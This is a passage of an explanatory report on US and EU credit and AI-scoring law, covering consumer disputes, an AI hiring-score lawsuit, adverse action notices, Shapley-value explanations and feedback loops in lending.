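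The researchers also interviewed 121 people who still had disputed items on their reports. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still believed something was wrong, and half of those planned to give up, mostly because the error seemed unimportant or they lacked time. Forty-nine of the 121 said they never received notice of the result, and 29 of the 56 who did recall a notice said it gave no explanation. These people were recalling events from a year earlier, but their answers suggest that the system explains its refusals badly, even if its corrections last.

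### Six million complaints

The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million, or 88%, were about credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

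Errors probably did not multiply almost sevenfold in under three years. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB describes its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". The agency blames AI tools that file on people's behalf and businesses that dispute accurate records to raise customers' scores, and has changed its complaint portal in response, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

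The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says that the agency found only 7% of the year's complaints not actionable and sent 90% to companies. These figures don't establish widespread abuse of the complaint process, but they don't rule it out either, because a dispute over an accurate record could still pass the agency's check. Consumer advocates and former CFPB employees told WTOP that the agency seems to be discouraging complaints. The agency has also proposed cutting the team that handles them by 40% from its size in early 2025. Complaint totals are a poor measure of the accuracy of credit records because complainants aren't a random sample.

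### Right records, wrong score

A score can be wrong even when every record behind it is right. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error at Equifax reportedly miscalculated about 12% of scores, some by 20 points or more, and people who checked their credit reports would have found nothing to dispute. On the scale in the scorecard example above, a 20-point difference doubles or halves the odds of repayment.

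Equifax argued in court that the act's accuracy duty does not cover credit scores. In September 2023 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the claim that the company had willfully broken the act (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million to settle, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Equifax could at least find the right scores by running the correct code.

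### Disputing a prediction

A bank statement can prove that a payment arrived on time, but no comparable record can prove that a person is not "unreliable" or "a poor fit". Eightfold AI, a California company that makes hiring software, gives employers a Match Score for each applicant, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Two job applicants who are suing the company say in their complaint, *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), that the software scores applicants by comparing their skills and job titles with the vacancy, and their profiles with those of strong performers in the same job. They say it also predicts each applicant's future job titles and how likely the applicant is to join a company like the employer.

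Suppose an applicant scores 2.5 and the recruiter reads only applications that score 4 or more. The applicant finds out and tries to dispute the score.

| Basis of the score | Evidence the applicant could offer |
|---|---|
| The software read a job as ending in 2021, but it ended in 2024 | A letter from the employer |
| The software missed a required skill | A certificate or a work sample |
| The software predicted a less senior next job | None, because the job lies in the future |
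| The profile looks unlike those of strong performers | None, without those employees' data |

If correcting the first two items raises the score to 3, the applicant is still below the cutoff and has only predictions left to dispute. If the legal test is whether the remaining item is accurate, Eightfold could truthfully answer that its model did produce a 3. The recruiter rejects the applicant, so nobody finds out how well they would have done the job.

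Even if an applicant is hired and does well, that does not prove the score wrong. If a score of 3 means that 40% of such applicants succeed, then about 40 in 100 should do well. The score is wrong if 70 do, but only someone with data on many applicants can discover that. The duty to use reasonable procedures therefore protects people from bad predictions better than the right to dispute does, because it could require a company to test its scores on groups of applicants. These tests would be incomplete, since employers see results only for the people they hire. Blattner and Nelson could follow refused mortgage applicants through their other debts, but an employer has no similar record of the people it turned away.

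The act does not require a reporting company to include risk scores or predictors when people ask to see their files, though it has separate rules for credit scores. Job applicants have a stronger right on paper, because an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give that person a copy.

Citron and Pasquale pointed out in 2014 that credit law covers people's credit history but not how companies derive scores from it. They want people to be able to challenge the decision itself with a human reviewer who can respond to concerns about the score's accuracy. The applicant in the example could show the reviewer references and past work, which are evidence about the applicant even though they can't disprove a prediction.

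### When an AI score is a consumer report

These rights apply only if the score is a consumer report. A consumer report can cover a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life as well as creditworthiness, but it must come from a consumer reporting agency. That is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to third parties. Neither definition depends on the technology used.

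The CFPB applied these definitions to hiring software in Circular 2024-06, published in November 2024. As Kistler and Bhaumik quote it, a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if it scores people with data from public sources or other employers. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the act, so the courts must now interpret it without the circular.

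Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026. Their suit may be the first to argue that an AI hiring tool broke the act, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. They say that Eightfold adds data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to what applicants submit, and that applicants can't see or correct the result. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per willful violation, which could add up across a large class of applicants.

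In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use (covered in MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a later brief, it denies compiling files on applicants from outside sources or selling reports (covered in MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Eightfold is in effect comparing itself to the maker of a spreadsheet, who does not become a reporting company when an employer uses the spreadsheet to rank résumés. The comparison fails if Eightfold supplies its own information about the applicant, which is why the two sides disagree so sharply about where the data come from.

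Training data are harder to classify. Records of other people's careers shape the score, but they are not information about this applicant. Under the circular's reading, the act would cover most vendors that train one model on many employers' data. Under a narrower reading, it would cover only vendors that look up the applicant in outside sources. Two applicants with the same score could then have different rights, depending on how the vendor obtained its data.

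TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether decades-old reporting law extends to such software. Kistler and Bhaumik respond by citing the congressional debates of 1970, in which one speaker feared that computers would reduce people to "impersonal 'blips'" and make them unemployable. The debates show that Congress had computerized files in mind, but they do not settle whether a company that supplies software to an employer is a reporting company.

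Tenant screening companies would have a harder time using Eightfold's defense, because they typically gather credit and court records from outside sources and sell the results to landlords. The tenant cases described earlier don't directly address that defense, since the SafeRent case was about discrimination and the RentGrow case relies on Washington, DC, consumer law. In the Eightfold case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by the end of that month.

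## Giving reasons for a refusal

People can dispute a false record only if they know it counted against them. Since 1976, US law has required lenders to tell refused applicants why. According to a Senate report from that year, applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example that they had just changed jobs or already owed too much. Lawmakers and regulators have since expected adverse action notices to teach people what to change, bring errors to light and expose discrimination.

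### What a notice must contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The official commentary on this part of Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
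- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection to credit. The example given is "age of automobile".
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty, which also covers landlords, employers and insurers. Anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, and used a credit score in the decision, must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because a lender may have refused for a reason outside the score. US credit scores leave out income, for example, so an applicant refused for low income wouldn't learn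 the reason from the key factors.

Federal Reserve examiners reported in July 2025 that they frequently found reasons in lenders' notices that were not specific enough, according to Today's General Counsel's *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (2025). Their examples included generic statements about a low credit score.

### Choosing the baseline

Most refused applicants fall short on several of a scorecard's factors, so the lender needs a baseline to pick the principal reasons. The commentary accepts two baselines, the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff and the average for all applicants. In both cases, the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

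The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a lender has a cutoff of 200 points and refuses an applicant who scores 170.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 75 | **15** | 78 | 18 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 37 | **12** | 39 | 14 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 36 | 6 | 57 | **27** |
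| Length of credit history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 52 | **32** |
| Time in current job | 35 | 30 | −5 | 34 | −1 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 260 | 90 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it will cite late payments and recent credit applications when it compares the applicant with people just above the cutoff, but length of credit history and card use when it compares the applicant with all applicants. Both notices would be lawful, though they share no reasons. The reasons differ because people who barely pass also tend to have short histories and heavily used cards, so these weaknesses don't set the applicant apart from them.

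If the lender listed four reasons, it would name the same four either way, but in a different order. The reasons match partly because this scorecard has only five factors. The lists could differ much more for a model with hundreds of inputs.

Neither list guarantees approval next time. If the applicant matched the people just above the cutoff on late payments and recent applications, the score would rise by 27 points to 197, still below the cutoff. Matching the average applicant on length of credit history would be enough, but it could take years.

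The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either baseline, which is a loose test when the two baselines can disagree this much. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) add in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that it is unclear whether lenders use either of the suggested methods.

### Shapley values

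Subtracting one column from another works for a scorecard because each factor adds its points independently. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Developers therefore use attribution methods, which divide a model's result among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players.

Suppose a model gives a reference applicant a 4% chance of default and the refused applicant 20%, and the two differ only in debt and income. If the reference applicant had the refused applicant's debt, the model would predict 10%. With the refused applicant's income instead, it would predict 6%. Changing debt first assigns 6 percentage points to debt and 10 to income. Changing income first assigns 2 to income and 14 to debt. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving debt 10 points and income 6, which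 add up to the 16-point gap.

This method divides the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline applicant's score fairly among the inputs, but the lender must still choose the baseline. In a points-based scorecard with no interactions, the Shapley values are exactly the shortfalls in the table above, and they change in the same way when the lender switches baseline.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies Shapley decomposition to credit card applications. The example lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is 25% or less, and the method compares refused applicants with a reference applicant whose chance is 1.6%. For one refused applicant, the length of credit history accounts for about 60% of the gap between the two predictions, and recent credit inquiries account for about 31%. The reference applicant is far safer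 than someone who barely qualifies, and a reference closer to 25% could have produced different shares and perhaps different reasons for the refusal.

The tests a lender could use to find the most accurate explanation can also disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare measures of how well an explanation reflects a model's behavior. One tests whether the named inputs alone would produce the same result. Another tracks how much the result changes when those inputs are removed. The paper proves that two such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

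Suppose an applicant has both a recent bankruptcy and several missed payments, and either alone would lead the model to refuse credit. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on a measure of sufficiency, since the bankruptcy is enough for a refusal, but badly on a measure of necessity, because the model would still refuse the applicant without it.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons for a refusal by their average Shapley contribution. They find that the rules and purposes of adverse action notices justify some of the choices in the procedure and leave others open, so regulators would have to settle the rest or leave them to lenders.

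### What the reasons assume

Another way to explain a refusal is to describe what would have reversed it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls this a counterfactual explanation and recommends describing the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have been enough. In the table above, suppose someone who uses almost none of their card limits gets 65 points for that factor. Paying off the cards would then raise the applicant's total to 205, so the explanation could name card use alone and omit late payments, the main reason under the first baseline.

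Barocas and colleagues observe that principal reasons are meant to show people what the lender held against them, while counterfactuals are meant to show them how to get a different result. Both list only a few inputs, and the researchers identify four assumptions that make such short lists look more helpful than they are.

An action that improves one input to a credit decision can worsen another. For example, a lender may tell an applicant to earn more. Changing jobs for a higher salary also resets the applicant's length of employment, which may count against them. An applicant who doesn't know that length of employment matters could follow the advice and be worse off.

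To identify the smallest change that would have reversed a refusal, the lender has to decide how much extra income is equivalent to an extra year in a job. It usually derives this from how widely each input varies in its data. One lender might equate a year with $5,000 of income and another with $10,000, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant.

Applicants have concerns other than the loan. For example, staying in a job to get a better credit score could mean turning down one with better health insurance, and the lender knows nothing about this.

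Advice based on the reasons for a refusal can fail when the lender's model isn't stable, isn't consistent or produces more than a yes or no. Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time someone has followed it. A model may also favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so giving "length of employment" as a reason doesn't show whether more or less time in a job would help. And an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheap one.

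Lenders can fix part of this by constraining a model so that, for example, more income never lowers a score. They could also honor their advice even if the model has since changed, as some scholars propose. But a lender would have to learn about an applicant's health, family and plans to know which change would be easiest, and Barocas and colleagues consider collecting that information worse than the problem it would solve. Giving applicants many alternative explanations would avoid the need for such data, but it could gradually reveal the model and help people game it.

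Lenders also gain power because they must choose which explanation to give. A lender could pick the one that steers an applicant toward the interest rate most profitable for the lender. Barocas and colleagues offer no evidence that lenders do this, but the worked example shows that existing rules would allow it.

The simplest remedy may be to say how incomplete the list of reasons is. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of language models' explanations for denied requests, notes that an applicant who learns one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, apply again and get another refusal. It recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or state that more than one applies. Naming every reason is practical for a benefit with a few fixed conditions, but for a credit model with hundreds of inputs, it is only practical to state that more than one applies.

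### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB first emphasized lenders' freedom. Its *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* noted that a lender need not explain how a factor affected an application, which could be useful when the model was complex.

The CFPB later took a stricter position in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 states that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand. A lender that can't produce the reasons can't lawfully use the model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form. Lenders may not tick the nearest item if it is not the real reason. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing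 history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, but they were only policy statements and did not bind lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and Regulation B's commentary still requires those reasons to be the actual ones and forbids lenders to tick the closest item on the checklist instead. The 2026 changes to Regulation B concern discrimination and special credit programs rather than notices.

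The CFPB's view of how these rules apply to particular cases, such as the profession and shopping examples, is no longer in effect, so applicants and state officials can't cite it as current. A lender that gives a vague reason when it relied on an unusual input still risks breaking the law. Even without the circulars, a lender must know its own reasons, because it cannot accurately report reasons it does not know.

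### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect a person. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Credit bureaus argued that they only supply scores and that lenders make the decisions. This could leave an applicant without a full explanation for a refusal, because the lender typically did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. SafeRent used a similar defense in the tenant screening case.

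A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which declined to reveal how it had weighted the data. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). The bureau then has to meet the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR and answer questions about the logic behind its scores.

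On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated credit decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, and this resembles a counterfactual explanation.

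The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defense. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in seeing the information. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

Directive 2023/2225, which applies through national law from November 20, 2026, sets a more specific rule for consumer credit. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and request a review. Unlike Article 22, the directive also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee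 approve the result. It is too early to know how lenders will explain their decisions under the directive.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already do so. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, therefore concludes that the directive governs credit scoring instead.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies can already automate decisions that are necessary for a contract. The proposal would let them do so even if a person could have made the same decision. The change required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It would make automated refusals easier to justify but keep the right to human review.

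### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that the European rules will fail if companies satisfy them with technical explanations. Shapley values and similar methods were developed to help engineers find faults in models. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret such output, and expects consumers to understand it no better. A company could then comply formally while the applicant learns nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

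The alternative is to ask for a justification. Górski compares the lender with a judge. A judge must give reasons that follow from the facts and the law, but need not describe the brain activity that led to the verdict. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply report that the expert decided the case. By the same reasoning, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal just by citing a credit bureau's score. It should set out the relevant facts, the rules it applied and an argument connecting them to the refusal, in terms the applicant can challenge.

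Requiring lenders to justify the factors they use would improve on a list of weights. American notices leave out this justification. An applicant who is given "length of residence" as a reason learns what counted but not why it should count. A lender that had to justify using the make of an applicant's phone might find it easier to drop that factor.

The proposal's weakness is that a justification can be persuasive but false. A judge's reasoning determines the verdict, at least in principle, whereas a bank could let a scoring model decide and write the justification afterward. Górski suggests that language models might draft the justifications, constrained by logical rules, but acknowledges that such models can invent facts. If the scoring model refused an applicant because of their profession and the letter made a good argument about income, the applicant would challenge the wrong reason.

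The requirement to give actual reasons protects against this, and the Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by asking for the principles actually applied. Górski's standard works better as an addition to that requirement than as a replacement, so that the lender would first identify the factors that led to the refusal and then defend their use.

### Learning what to change

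The best evidence on whether scores and reasons change people's behavior comes from borrowers who had not been refused anything. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman's *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2019) describes an experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student lender. From June 2015, every customer could log in and see their FICO score with two reasons for it. Sallie Mae also sent quarterly emails to about 90% of them, chosen at random, saying that the score was available but not what it was.

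| Outcome | With emails compared with no emails |
|---|---|
| Viewed the score page within two years | 31.4% compared with 19.0% |
| Had a payment at least 30 days late, after one year | 0.7 percentage points lower, from 17.5% |
| Average FICO score after one year | 0.7 points higher |

These averages include many people who never opened an email. For people who looked at the page because of the emails, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that the chance of a late payment fell by 9 percentage points and the score rose by 8.2 points. These estimates assume the emails worked only by getting people to look at the page. The effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, though the gain in scores mostly lasted.

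The reasons may have contributed little. About 30% of the borrowers saw a reason that suggested no action, such as the length of time they had held their accounts, and late payments fell among them too. In a survey, people who got the emails were no better at identifying good credit habits, but more than 90% of respondents already answered correctly on nearly every question about them. The people who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their own scores. This suggests that people paid on time more often because they had a more accurate idea of their scores, rather than because they learned what to do. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the payment data.

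The gains were also uneven. Late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points among borrowers with scores from 600 to 638, compared with an average of 0.4 points among everyone else. People with the lowest scores, who often had debts more than 90 days overdue, gained much less than those just above them. Refused applicants probably include many people with such low scores.

People therefore seem to learn what to change at least as well from a current score as from a list of reasons, and a score avoids the problem of baselines. A score is also easier to deliver before a refusal than after one. The experiment does not show that people became better off overall, because Homonoff and colleagues had no data on borrowers' savings or income.

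### Finding errors

Even a notice with imperfect reasons can help people find errors, because it prompts them to check their files. If the notice cites late payments and the person has never paid late, they know where to look. The Federal Reserve Board and FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* quotes a Senate committee that in 2003 called the notice the "primary tool" in the Fair Credit Reporting Act for discovering mistakes.

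The committee worried that adverse action notices were becoming obsolete. A lender that offers worse terms instead of refusing generally doesn't have to send one if the borrower accepts. As lenders replaced refusals with higher prices, fewer people would learn of errors in their files. Congress responded by requiring a separate notice for borrowers given worse terms, and the two agencies' regulations put that requirement into effect.

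More detailed explanations do not always help people spot mistakes. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority with 8,860 adults. Participants imagined themselves as five applicants, judged whether an algorithm had decided each case correctly, and were paid for every right answer. Some decisions relied on wrong data, and others on flawed logic, such as ignoring a relevant fact. Participants saw one of four explanations: all the data available to the algorithm, only the factors that mattered, a mixture of the two, or the mixture plus the exact decision rule.

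On average, people judged best when they saw all the available data. Seeing it helped them notice flawed logic but made them worse at noticing wrong data, possibly because they had more to read. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged worse on average. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the exact rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule made sense.

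The study used invented applicants and a simple algorithm, and real applicants should spot false records more easily because they know their own history. Still, the results favor short notices that name specific records over long accounts of the model. They also support testing how well notices work instead of asking people whether they like them, because confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

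### Exposing discrimination

An applicant can learn little about discrimination from a single notice. Someone refused for "length of credit history" can't tell whether the lender approved others with equally short histories, or whether the factor disproportionately excludes recent immigrants. Answering either question requires many applicants' files, which only the lender and its examiners have.

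Barocas and colleagues point out that counterfactual explanations favor factors that are easy to change, so such explanations could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic. Principal reasons are better here if the lender reports them honestly.

A notice that gives the reasons for a refusal creates a record. If a lender tells a Black applicant that their income is too low and approves white applicants with the same income and otherwise similar files, an examiner can use the stated reason as evidence of disparate treatment. The duty to give reasons may also deter lenders from deciding on grounds they would not want to put in writing. This deterrent is weaker for machine-learning models, because a model can pick up proxies for race without anyone choosing them.

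Notices have become even less useful for detecting discrimination since the CFPB stopped using disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency's supervision now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A notice that accurately lists a neutral factor provides no such evidence, even if the factor's effects are very unequal. Examiners could learn more by comparing approvals and reasons across thousands of applicants than by reading any single notice.

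## How a bad score can make itself true

Comparing many applicants' files can expose unequal treatment, but it can't show whether a score helped to cause the defaults it predicted. A lender that refuses people or charges them more changes what happens to them next, and which records exist about them. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a score changes the person's situation or the data and so changes later scores. Credit scoring can produce at least three:

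- The missing-data loop: refused applicants get no chance to repay, so the lender never collects the records that could prove it wrong.
- The price loop: people with low scores pay higher interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.
- The spillover loop: a bad credit record costs someone a job or an apartment, and the loss leads to more missed payments.

The main legal remedy is expiry, the removal of negative records from a person's file after a set number of years. Expiry also helps researchers, because a person's file improves on a known date even though the person has not changed.

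### Refused applicants and missing data

The lender in the scorecard example earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default, so it needs 90% of borrowers to repay to break even. Suppose it believes that 88% of a certain group would repay, when 92% actually would. It expects to lose 2 per loan and refuses the whole group, although it would have earned 2 per loan. The next year it retrains its model on the loans it made, which include none to this group, so its estimate stays at 88%.

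A lender that expects 92% of a group of borrowers to repay, when only 88% will, makes the loans, loses money and discovers its mistake. Estimates that are too pessimistic tend to last longer, because the lender rejects those borrowers and doesn't see whether they would have repaid.

A lender can find out that its belief is wrong by approving some people its model would refuse. If the group's true repayment rate is 92% and the lender makes 1,000 loans to its members, it should see about 920 repayments, give or take 17, which is clearly more than the 880 it expected. With only 100 loans, it should see about 92, give or take 5, so it could easily see 88 and conclude that it had been right. The larger test costs about 2,000 if the pessimistic belief is correct and earns about 2,000 if it is wrong. But the lender bears the whole cost, while its rivals can find the successful borrowers through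 the credit bureaus and offer them loans too.

Lenders can also check how refused applicants repay other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgage applicants, but only if someone else has lent to them. If every lender uses the same bureau score and a similar cutoff, refused applicants will have few other debts to observe. Refusals also help keep thin files thin, because a refused applicant gains no new account.

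### When a loan lowers the borrower's score

A loan can also hurt the person who gets it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of lending in which a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Its simulations assume a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. If p is the probability of repayment, the average change in score is 75p − 150(1 − p), so a loan lowers the borrower's score on average when p is below two-thirds.

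The table applies these numbers to the lender above.

| Probability of repayment | Lender's average result per loan | Borrower's average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +5.0 | +63.8 |
| 90% | 0.0 | +52.5 |
| 88% | −2.0 | +48.0 |
| 70% | −20.0 | +7.5 |
| 60% | −30.0 | −15.0 |

When an applicant's chance of repaying is between about 67% and 90%, a loan would raise their score on average, but the lender refuses because it would lose money. Still, at 70%, three in ten borrowers would default and lose 150 points. The 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are also assumptions, and a larger loss would move the threshold above two-thirds.

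Liu and colleagues used the model to test two fairness rules on the credit scores that the Federal Reserve Board had collected in 2003. One rule makes the lender approve the same share of Black and white applicants. The other makes it approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. (Both usually require a separate cutoff for each race, which may be unlawful.)

When a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, because the lender had to approve many who would default. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates did not lower the average. The larger loss makes the lender start with a very high cutoff, so it can approve many more people before it reaches those whom a loan would hurt. Equal approval rates among only the people who would repay never lowered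 the average score in these simulations, though Liu and colleagues prove that they can in other populations.

In their model, the case for fairness rules is stronger when lenders underestimate a group, as in the missing-data example. Those lenders start out refusing too many people, so a rule that raises approvals is less likely to raise them too far.

The model assumes that a refusal does no harm. But in an example from *FairSense* (2025), a refused person applies to several other lenders, and the resulting inquiries on their credit file lower their score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this effect but consider it small compared with the effect of a default.

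### Predictions that change their own target

A high interest rate can cause a default by raising the monthly payment. A three-year loan of $9,000 costs about $290 a month at 10% interest and $382 at 30%. A borrower who can spare $350 a month will keep up at 10% and fall behind at 30%. If the lender charged 30% because its model predicted default, the default appears to confirm the model. A larger down payment is also a harsh term, but it leaves less to repay, which may be one reason that defaults fell at the used-car company studied by Einav and colleagues.

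*Performative Prediction* (2020) provides a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose that a group's default rate is 4% plus half of whatever rate the lender predicts, because the lender charges more when it predicts more defaults. A prediction of 12% then produces a default rate of 10%. The lender retrains its model, predicts 10% and gets 9%, then predicts 9% and gets 8.5%. The rates approach 8%, where prediction and outcome agree and retraining changes nothing, which is called performative stability.

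An auditor who compared the stable model's predictions with the outcomes would find them accurate, although the lender's own prices cause half of the defaults. If the lender had predicted no defaults and priced its loans accordingly, only 4% of borrowers would have defaulted.

*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the example, predictions would rise with every round if each extra point of predicted default caused more than one extra point of actual default.

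*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be far from the best one, even for the decision maker. At the stable point in the example, the average squared error is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. A model that predicted no defaults would have an error of only 0.04, because its low prices would prevent many defaults. The paper also gives conditions under which a decision maker can search for the best model directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining can reach a stable point faster, and in a wider range of problems, if it also uses data from earlier rounds.

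None of this mathematics determines how strongly real borrowers respond to a score. The best available evidence comes from borrowers whose records disappeared.

### When a bankruptcy leaves the file

Most Americans who file for bankruptcy use Chapter 7 or Chapter 13. Under Chapter 7, they give up assets above a legal limit, and the court cancels most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets, repay part of the debt over three to five years, and have the rest canceled. Credit bureaus must remove a Chapter 7 bankruptcy from credit reports after ten years, and they voluntarily remove a completed Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven.

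*What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) followed 44,353 people with a Chapter 7 bankruptcy on file and 20,000 people without one from 1994 to 1997. It compared changes in credit scores and limits in the tenth year after bankruptcy, when the record disappears, with changes in other years. People whose scores had been just below the median moved ahead of 19% of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably because their files contained other bad news.

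The improvement did not last. In April 1996, people whose bankruptcies had been removed from their credit records scored 6 points higher than others who had started with the same score. By September 1997 they scored 8 points lower and had more debt and more late payments. Musto concludes that lenders who could no longer see the bankruptcies gave these borrowers too much credit.

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) used a better comparison group. It set Chapter 13 filers, whose bankruptcy record disappeared from their credit reports after seven years, against Chapter 7 filers, whose record stayed for another three. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel until the Chapter 13 records were removed. The paper used credit files for about 300,000 people and, to measure employment, tax records for 3.5 million.

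| Outcome | Average before removal | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score, first year | 594 | +9.4 points |
| Credit score, third year | 594 | +2.2 points |
| Total credit card limit, third year | $2,784 | +$1,328 |
| Total credit card balance, third year | $1,819 | +$781 |
| Share with a mortgage, first year | 41.0% | +2.0 percentage points |
| Share with a wage job, third year | 87.5% | −0.2 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

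The mortgage effect came entirely from the years 2008 to 2011, when lenders had tightened their standards. Before the financial crisis, people with a bankruptcy on file could get mortgages anyway.

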